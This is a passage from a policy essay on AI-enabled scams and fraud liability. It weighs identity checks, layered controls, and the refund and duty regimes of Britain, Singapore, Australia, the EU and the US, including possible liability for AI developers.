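Many of these businesses rely on checking who the customer is. Registrars, advertising networks and phone carriers can ask for identity papers, and banks and exchanges usually must. Criminals can now use AI to make an image of a passport, or a moving face to match it for a video check. As early as 2003, *e-crime solutions and crime displacement* listed "identity deception to obtain registration" as a likely response to registration rules.

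Some Chinese advertisers on Meta have already used AI to forge documents for such checks. The FBI describes job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews and whose lip movements do not quite match the sound. They usually seem to want access to the employer's computer network.

The FBI's complaint data are only an indirect measure. In 2025, 460 of 31,675 identity theft complaints mentioned AI, or 1.5%, and they accounted for 0.9% of identity theft losses. Among employment complaints, 691 of 24,688 mentioned AI, or 2.8%. These figures probably miss most forged documents, because a person whose name is on a fake passport may learn that someone opened an account but has no reason to know how the forger made the picture.

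To judge an identity check, we need to know what share of forgeries it accepts and what share of honest customers it rejects. A firm that announces only how many fakes it caught reveals neither. Even a low acceptance rate may not be enough, because AI makes forgeries cheap. If a check accepts 2% of forgeries, a gang can expect one account from 50 attempts and ten from 500. To keep the expected number at one for 500 attempts, the firm would have to cut the acceptance rate to 0.2% or limit applications from the same device or payment card.

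A shared weakness also undermines the protection that several checks should give together. Suppose a scammer needs accounts with a registrar, an advertising network, a carrier and a bank, and each accepts 20% of forged identities. If the four checks fail independently, the chance that one forged identity passes all of them is

0.2⁴ = 0.16%

If all four use the same software and make the same mistakes, the chance is 20%, or 125 times as high. The gang can also use a different name with each business, so that it needs only one success at each. Four checks then give much less protection than the multiplication suggests, unless the businesses compare the names, devices and payment cards they see.

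Checks that do not depend on an image are harder to defeat this way. For example, a better fake passport does not help a scammer pass Google's authorization check on financial advertisers, because the check relies on the regulator's list.

Document checks don't stop someone who uses a real identity. A mule can open a bank account with a genuine passport and then let a gang use the account. If firms get better at spotting AI forgeries, gangs may recruit more mules, who cost more than forged images and can lead the police to their recruiters. The fraud would then move, but to a slower and riskier method.

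### Whether the layers add up

If several controls each stop some scams, their combined effect depends on whether they stop the same ones. Suppose three controls each prevent 20% of the scams that reach them. If their successes are independent, together they prevent

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

If all three catch the same careless scammers, they prevent only 20%, and the second and third controls add cost without benefit.

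Some of the controls overlap. When a phishing page is already on a browser blocklist, suspending its domain protects only people whose software does not use that list. A model's refusal and a spam filter may both stop the crudest phishing emails. Overlap is still useful when one control often fails, as refusals do.

Taiwan's experience suggests that measures can add up, because scam advertisements fell much further there than verification alone is likely to explain.

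Controls can also make each other more effective by blocking the routes scammers would switch to. If the refund rule did push £39 million of British fraud into transfers abroad, a new check that stopped half of it would save £19.5 million and raise the combined net reduction from £34 million to £53.5 million, provided the scammers did not move again. The check on foreign transfers might seem too small to be worthwhile if it were measured alone.

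*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of a fraud community on the underground forum Dread, cites research showing that online crime has become more modular and specialized. A gang that buys its website, phone numbers and money laundering from separate sellers can replace one seller without rebuilding the rest, which makes displacement more likely. But each seller may serve many gangs, and a few well-connected people often link different criminal communities. Action against these sellers and people could disrupt scams that no single bank or AI company would have connected.

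Layers add the most protection when one firm warns another in time to act, as WhatsApp did when it gave OpenAI a lead about the Cambodian network. The FBI describes a case that began in March 2025, when an older person in Missouri who was buying a property followed false payment instructions in an email and sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI asked banks to freeze the account. In April, scammers tricked a city government office in Oregon into sending over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the transfer and contacted the sending bank, which recalled the money.

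## Who should be responsible: present laws and the arguments

A warning like the one in the Oregon case helps only if the firm that receives it acts. Lawmakers can require firms to act, make them pay for victims' losses, or both. Britain relies mainly on refunds by banks. Singapore, Australia, the European Union and the United States have each adopted or proposed something different, and none of the four schemes is aimed at companies that make AI models.

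### Singapore's order of liability

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on December 16, 2024. According to the law firm Allen & Gledhill (2024), it gives banks, some payment firms and mobile carriers specific duties to prevent phishing, and a firm that breaches one of these duties is expected to pay victims.

Fintech News Singapore describes the method as a "waterfall". If the bank failed in any of its duties, it pays the whole loss. If the bank did everything required but the carrier did not, the carrier pays the whole loss. If both met their duties, the victim pays.

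The duties are specific enough to check afterwards. A bank must impose a 12-hour wait before anyone can make risky changes from a newly activated login device, send alerts in real time, and let customers freeze their accounts at any hour. Goh and Tok, in *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams*, write that after a public consultation the authorities added a duty to watch for fraud. A carrier must block texts with unauthorized sender names and filter out known malicious links.

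This makes it fairly clear who pays, but gives a firm little reason to do more than the list requires. IMDA's *Shared Responsibility Framework for Phishing Scams* (2023) also limits the framework to unauthorised payments that result from phishing, where criminals steal a password and move the money themselves. That excludes cases where a fake fund manager persuades the victim to send the money, and most of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI were of that kind.

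### Australia's duties for banks, carriers and platforms

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers more kinds of business. The Australian Treasury (2026) announced in May that banks, carriers and key digital platforms would be the first sectors under it. The framework's six principles cover governance, prevention, detection, disruption, response and reporting. Three require firms to take "reasonable steps", and a code for each sector gives the details, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia's world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*.

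A firm can face a penalty of up to A$50 million for each breach of the rules, and victims can sue for damages. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026) reports that draft rules also proposed automatic refunds for verified losses under A$3,000, without a full investigation. That could spare victims of small purchase scams a long dispute. For larger losses, compensation depends on whether a firm failed in its duties, so a victim of a new kind of scam could get nothing if every firm had taken reasonable steps.

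Victims can take complaints about all three sectors to one body, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority. Most of the duties start on March 31, 2027, and more follow by the end of that year, according to the *Scams Prevention Framework* from ASIC, the regulator for the banks' part of the scheme. There is therefore no evidence yet of how much fraud the framework prevents.

### The EU's refund right and what platforms would owe

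The EU is close to adopting a Payment Services Regulation. Its governments approved the text by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026, according to Council voting results cited in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a European Parliament committee approved it on December 1 and that the full Parliament is due to vote on December 14. Most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, in autumn 2028 at the earliest.

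The compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), entitles consumers to a refund if they send money to someone posing as their bank. The impostor must have used a channel that appears to belong to the bank, such as its phone number or a copy of its app. The bank must refund the full amount unless it can prove that the customer committed fraud or was grossly negligent. Someone who pays a fake police officer, grandson or investment adviser has no such right. The stated reasons are that refunding every fraud would cost payment firms too much and might make customers less careful.

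If a platform knew about illegal content and did not remove it promptly, it would have to compensate banks for payments they had to refund because of that content. René Repasi, who negotiated the regulation for the European Parliament, called this "a win for the Parliament" in its *Payment services deal*.

The platform's liability is limited because it depends on the bank's. Suppose a bank tells Facebook about a deepfake advertisement for a fake exchange, Facebook leaves it up, and a customer loses €10,000. The exchange never posed as the customer's bank, so the bank owes no refund under this rule and Facebook has nothing to repay. This part of the regulation leaves out victims of investment scams, the kind of scam for which advertisements are most useful.

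Carriers would have to take measures against impersonation fraud, including number spoofing, but the clause that makes platforms compensate banks doesn't cover carriers. According to the think tank ECIPE (2024), the Parliament had wanted both carriers and platforms to be financially liable if they failed to remove fraudulent content after a warning.

Two other provisions could do more about fake investments. Very large platforms and search engines would have to ask financial advertisers for proof of authorization and refuse ads from any that provide none. They would also have to make "best efforts" to check the proof, for instance against official registers. Together, these rules would make a version of Google's authorization check compulsory across the EU. A scammer could still copy a real firm's registration number, and an automated check might confirm only that the number exists.

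The other provision requires both the sending and the receiving bank to monitor a payment for fraud. If the victim's bank can't show that both did so, it must refund the money, whatever kind of scam it was. This could help some victims of investment scams, but the bank can avoid the refund by showing that both banks monitored the payment, even if they did it poorly.

The new regulation would protect customers less than present law in one respect. A Polish woman lost about €700 after entering her bank login on a fake website, and her bank refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in October 2026 that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment immediately even if it considers the customer grossly negligent, though it can try to recover the money afterwards (*Payment services*, 2026). Under the new regulation, a bank with good reason to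 suspect gross negligence could withhold the refund for up to 15 business days while it investigates.

### The SCAM Act in the United States

American federal law generally makes banks refund transfers that a customer did not authorize, but not those that a scammer persuaded the customer to make. The U.S. Senate's *Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct Act* (2026), or SCAM Act, a bill introduced in February, would leave that rule unchanged and instead put a duty on social media platforms.

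A platform would have to check each advertiser's legal name, location and government identification before running a paid advertisement, and take reasonable measures against stolen and synthetic identities. After a report, it would have 72 hours to investigate and another 24 hours to remove the advertisement if it broke the rules. A scam advertisement could therefore stay up for as long as four days after someone reported it, which is long enough for a campaign that costs less than £100 per advertisement.

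The bill would let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, and state attorneys general enforce its requirements. Victims could sue for their losses, and a court could award up to three times that amount if the platform acted knowingly. The bill would also remove a defense platforms often use in such cases, Section 230(c)(1) of the Communications Act, which prevents courts from treating them as the publisher of other people's content.

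Under the bill, a platform could protect itself by getting the FTC to approve its fraud detection program and showing that it enforces the program. This would give companies a clear target, but the FTC would have to notice when an approved program stopped working. The bill defines a platform as a service that mainly hosts a forum for users' content. That definition covers Facebook but probably not a search engine that sells ads, so scammers could move their ad spending to search engines.

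Two representatives introduced a matching House bill eight days later, according to *Meuser, Correa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Crack Down on Predatory Online Scammers* (2026), from Representative Dan Meuser's office. In October, a Resistbot petition was still asking Congress to pass the bill. A New York State Senate bill, the *SAFE platforms act*, would also require platforms to know their customers.

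### One loss under three sets of rules

Suppose Anna gets a text, apparently from her bank, about a suspicious payment. A caller with an AI-generated voice then phones from what looks like the bank's number and persuades her to move 10,000 (in pounds, Singapore dollars or euros, depending on where she lives) to a "safe" account. That account is at another bank in the same country and belongs to a money mule.

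In Britain, Anna's bank can deduct £100 and must refund £9,900. The mule's bank then repays half of the refund, so each bank loses £4,950. In Singapore, the framework doesn't apply because Anna made the payment herself, so she bears the loss unless her bank chooses to help. Under the EU's new regulation, her bank would refund the full €10,000 once she had reported the scam to the bank and the police.

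Changing how the scam works changes who pays:

| How Anna loses the money | Britain | Singapore | EU, under the new regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fake bank employee persuades her to send it | Her bank and the mule's bank, except for £100 | Anna | Her bank |
| She types her password into a fake bank website and criminals send it | Her bank | Her bank if it breached a duty; if not, her carrier if it breached one; otherwise Anna | Her bank, which can claim from a platform that knowingly left the page up |
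| A deepfake advertisement persuades her to send it to a fake investment firm's mule | Her bank and the mule's bank, except for £100 | Anna | Anna, unless her bank can't show that both banks monitored the payment |

*The table assumes that Anna was not grossly negligent and that she reports the scam in time. It leaves out small deductions for unauthorised payments.*

Britain protects Anna best in these cases, but she would lose that protection if the fake firm had her send the money through a cryptocurrency account in her own name. A carrier pays in only one of the nine outcomes, and the company whose model produced the caller's voice pays in none.

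### The cheapest way to prevent a loss

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should try to minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Liability should therefore often fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For fraud, the comparison would be

cost per pound saved = (firms' costs + burden on honest users) ÷ net reduction in fraud

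Most of the relevant figures exist only for Britain's refund rule. The rule costs firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year and achieves a net reduction of £34 million to £73 million, which works out to about £0.60 to £1.65 for each pound saved, before counting any burden on customers. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for registrars, platforms, carriers or AI companies, so nobody can prove which of them is the cheapest cost avoider.

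Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested a way around this problem in 1972. Lawmakers need only decide who is best placed to compare the costs and act on the result. That party then has a reason to find the cheapest methods itself. Britain's rule works this way, since it makes banks pay for fraud but lets them choose their own software and staffing levels.

Research on the economics of computer security suggests that the party best placed to prevent a loss takes less care when someone else bears it. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson compared how countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove that a customer who denied making a withdrawal was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless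 and suffered more fraud than American banks, even though they spent more on security.

A firm will usually spend money on prevention only if it saves at least that much itself. Suppose a bank can buy four tools that cost £1 million each. The first would prevent £5 million of fraud, the second another £3 million, the third £1.5 million and the fourth £0.8 million. The first three are worth buying for society because each prevents more fraud than it costs. A bank that bears all the losses will buy all three. A bank that bears half of them will buy only two, because the third would save it just £0.75 million. A bank that bears a fifth only breaks even on the first tool, and one that bears none has no financial reason to buy any.

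A firm has less incentive to prevent scams if it earns money from them, because prevention reduces its income as well as raising its costs. A fine makes prevention worthwhile for such a firm only if the expected amount exceeds what the firm earns and saves by doing nothing. Meta expected its fines to be smaller than the revenue at stake.

### What the principle implies for each business

Banks are good candidates for liability because they see the payment, can hold it, and can spread losses over many customers. The bank that holds the money mule's account should bear part of the cost, since it accepted the mule as a customer and sees the stolen money arrive. The same reasoning applies to cryptocurrency exchanges. Britain's liability rules exclude payments to exchanges, so an exchange has little financial reason to question a frightened customer who is buying cryptocurrency for the first time.

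Advertising networks can reject a scam ad before anyone sees it, but they earn money by running it. Meta's estimates of what prevention would cost it are higher than the cost to society, because most of the cost it feared from verifying every advertiser was lost revenue. Losing revenue from scammers isn't a cost to society. The costs to society are the checks themselves and the sales that honest advertisers lose if they are delayed or wrongly banned. A company can't be expected to ignore lost revenue, which is a reason for the law to make running scam ads cost the company more than it earns from them.

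Full liability would work badly for most registrars. If one domain in 1,000 led to a $150,000 loss and the registrar had to pay, it would need to add $150 to the price of every name. Honest buyers would pay most of that. Duties aimed at the riskiest buyers, such as checks on new customers who order hundreds of names, would cost much less. Liability is more suitable for a registrar that keeps selling to a customer after repeated reports, because it can avoid further liability by closing one account.

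Carriers also connect too many calls to cover the losses from each one. Singapore's approach suits them better because it holds a carrier responsible for a particular failure, such as delivering a text under an unregistered name. The United States could apply the same principle by making carriers pay if they keep accepting calls from a company after several traces have identified it as a source of scams.

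### Liability for AI developers

Narayanan, Kapoor and Rescorla would put most defenses after the model, partly because a model rarely has enough context to recognize a scam. Calabresi's principle also supports this if refusals send most scammers to another model, because the developer's spending then does little to reduce scams overall, while honest users still have requests refused.

That reasoning applies mainly to refusals. An AI company that already knows an account belongs to a scam gang can easily close it, and the company's records may identify victims who are still paying. The company also has information that banks lack, such as the Klub Romantis gang's daily reports on its victims.

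Heiding and Lermen want governments to consider requiring this kind of monitoring and imposing civil liability for losses caused by inadequate safety measures. They acknowledge OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts but object that such measures are voluntary and vary between companies. A legal duty would also bind companies that compete by offering fewer restrictions. Liability would let victims sue a company that they can locate and that can pay damages, which is usually not possible with a gang in Cambodia.

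But victims would have trouble winning. A victim has the scammer's messages but usually no way to learn which model was used to write them. The victim would also need to prove that the company's safeguards were inadequate and that better ones would have prevented the loss. Courts commonly ask whether the defendant's failure more likely than not caused the harm. If only 20% of refused scammers fail to switch, as in the earlier rough estimate, a refusal would have prevented the loss one time in five, so the victim would lose even against a careless developer. A court that instead awarded damages in proportion to that chance would make the developer pay $2,000 of a $10,000 loss.

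The case for liability is stronger when a company's model runs the whole scam. In the dating-app case, Anthropic had records of Claude's conversations with customers. A customer who could obtain those records would know what the model had said. If a company had such records and ignored clear warnings about the account, a court could hold it responsible for what happened afterwards without deciding whether the model should have refused the first request.

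Downloadable models make any such law harder to design, because their makers can't monitor how people use them. If the law exempts those makers, scammers have even more reason to use their models. If it holds the makers liable for every misuse, they may stop releasing models that researchers and small businesses depend on. An American or European court would also find it hard to make a Chinese developer with no local assets pay damages.

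Compulsory monitoring also intrudes on privacy, because a company looking for scams has to examine conversations that are almost all innocent. The EU's regulation forbids general monitoring of communications when carriers look for impersonation fraud, and a duty on AI companies would need similar limits. Heiding and Lermen would not rely on developers alone, and also propose digital signatures that let people verify who sent them a message, and identity checks for people who buy domain names.

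Recent laws and cases on harm from AI fit fraud only partly:

- The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. A scam victim would still need to prove that the defect caused the loss.
- California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops developers from defending themselves by saying that an AI system acted autonomously. They can still dispute that it caused the harm.
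- The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on sale after December 9, 2026, includes software but excludes purely financial losses. Those are the losses most scam victims suffer.
- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed in May 2025. The case concerned a boy who had used the chatbot before his suicide, so the link between the product and the person harmed was more direct than in most scams.

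The European Commission also proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused harm, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive might have helped fraud victims, because proof is the main weakness in their cases.

On present evidence, a duty on AI companies to investigate accounts, act on warnings and tell banks and platforms about active scams is easier to justify than general liability for losses. The duty would use information that only the AI company has, and a regulator could enforce it without proving what each scammer would have done without the AI model.

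### The dispute between banks and platforms

Banks argue that they pay for scams that other companies fail to stop. European banking and payment associations have lobbied to extend liability beyond payment firms, according to Vixio's *Big Tech Pushes Back Against Brussels Fraud Liability Plans*. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators introduce bill requiring online platforms to crack down on scam ads* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association supports the SCAM Act. The Australian Banking Association has welcomed the plan to hold platforms and carriers accountable, which may include making them compensate victims.

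The banks have a good argument. By the time a victim opens the banking app, a scammer may have spent weeks persuading them, and the bank has minutes to change their mind. A platform can stop the same scam when the victim is only looking at an advertisement. Fairness is another reason to hold platforms responsible. Senator Ruben Gallego, one of the bill's sponsors, argued in a statement from Senator Bernie Moreno's office that a company that makes money from advertisements has a responsibility to make sure they aren't fraudulent.

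But the platform where a scam starts is not necessarily the company that can stop it at the lowest cost. A platform doesn't see the payment, and its advertiser checks don't cover messages or free listings. Banks also supply the mule accounts. If platforms had to reimburse banks for every refund, banks would have less reason to keep improving their own controls, and Britain's experience suggests that banks improve those controls under financial pressure.

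Platforms say verifying advertisers has a limited effect, and Meta's own tests support this. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, said the EU deal "sides with Big Banks and Telcos" and helps fraudsters, according to Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new Payment Services Regulation*.

The limited effect of verification is a weak reason to reject liability, because liability would let platforms use whatever works better. A company that has more effective tools, as Meta says it does, should prefer a rule based on results to one that requires identity checks.

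The legal test matters as much as who pays. Under the EU's test, a platform owes money only if it knew about the content, so a platform that looks less carefully may face less risk of having to pay. Banks can reduce this problem by reporting scams, as the regulation requires when a fraud begins with online content, but a report usually comes after the first victim has been defrauded. The SCAM Act would require checks before an advertisement runs, which could protect that victim too, but a platform might comply by following an approved procedure that scammers had already learned to pass.

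### When several firms share the loss

Dividing a loss among more firms can leave each with too little reason to prevent it. In the earlier example, a bank that bore a fifth of the losses only broke even on its best tool. If a bank, a money mule's bank, a platform, a carrier and an AI company split every loss equally, each would bear a fifth and be in the same position. Each might also wait for the others to act, since it would benefit from their spending without paying for it.

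Sharing responsibility can also delay refunds. The platform may blame the bank for ignoring an unusual payment, while the bank blames the platform for the advertisement and both blame the carrier for the call. The victim, who knows the least about what each company did, is also the least able to wait for the money.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this by deciding separately who refunds the victim and who bears the cost in the end. The EU court relied on that distinction in the Polish case. A bank can pay the victim first and then claim from the firm that failed, which has better records and lawyers than the victim. British and EU rules both work roughly this way, though Britain allows claims only against the mule's bank.

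Firms don't have to share the loss equally. Singapore makes one firm pay the whole loss, but only if that firm breached a duty. Because a firm can avoid the whole loss by meeting its duties, it has a strong reason to meet them, whatever other firms do. But if every firm meets its duties, the victim bears the loss, even if all the firms could cheaply have done more. A combined rule could make banks refund every victim and let them recover the money from platforms, carriers or AI companies that breached a specific duty. Banks would then have a reason to look for new ways to prevent scams, and the other firms would have a reason to meet their duties.

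Settling such a claim could cost more than the loss itself in, for example, an £80 purchase scam, so firms might do better to agree on fixed shares for small claims and argue only over large ones. Australia's single complaints body could simplify disputes among several firms, but it has yet to be tested on them.

### Why displacement favors common rules

A national regulator usually counts only the fraud its own residents suffer. Suppose a control costs a country $60 million a year and cuts its fraud by $100 million, but half of that fraud moves to a neighboring country. The first country gains $40 million and the neighbor loses $50 million, a combined loss of $10 million. If both countries adopt the control and the fraud has nowhere else to go, each gains $40 million, a combined gain of $80 million.

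The problem is clearest in advertising, where Meta's auction automatically moved blocked scam spending out of Taiwan. It also affects payments. Britain can make a British bank that holds a money mule's account pay half of a victim's refund, but it can't make a foreign bank do so, and its refund rule doesn't cover transfers abroad. An international agreement could make the receiving bank pay wherever it is.

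The EU's regulation comes closest to this, with the same refund right and advertiser checks in all 27 countries. It also addresses a form of displacement by firms, in which payment companies could choose a home country with weak enforcement and serve customers elsewhere from there.

Common rules are slow to make. The regulation was proposed in 2023 and would take effect in late 2028 at the earliest, while a scammer can change AI models in an afternoon. A mistake in common rules, such as leaving investment victims out of the main refund right, would also affect every country at once. And differences between countries are useful to researchers. Taiwan's advertising rules and Britain's refunds provided evidence because other places had not yet done the same.

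Countries could agree on how to measure fraud before they agree on who pays for it. The EU's regulation would require payment firms to report how many fraudulent payments they refunded, how many refunds they refused and why. European authorities would publish the totals every year. If Britain, Singapore and Australia published losses in the same form, dated by when the victim paid, researchers could see whether fraud that fell in one country had moved to another.
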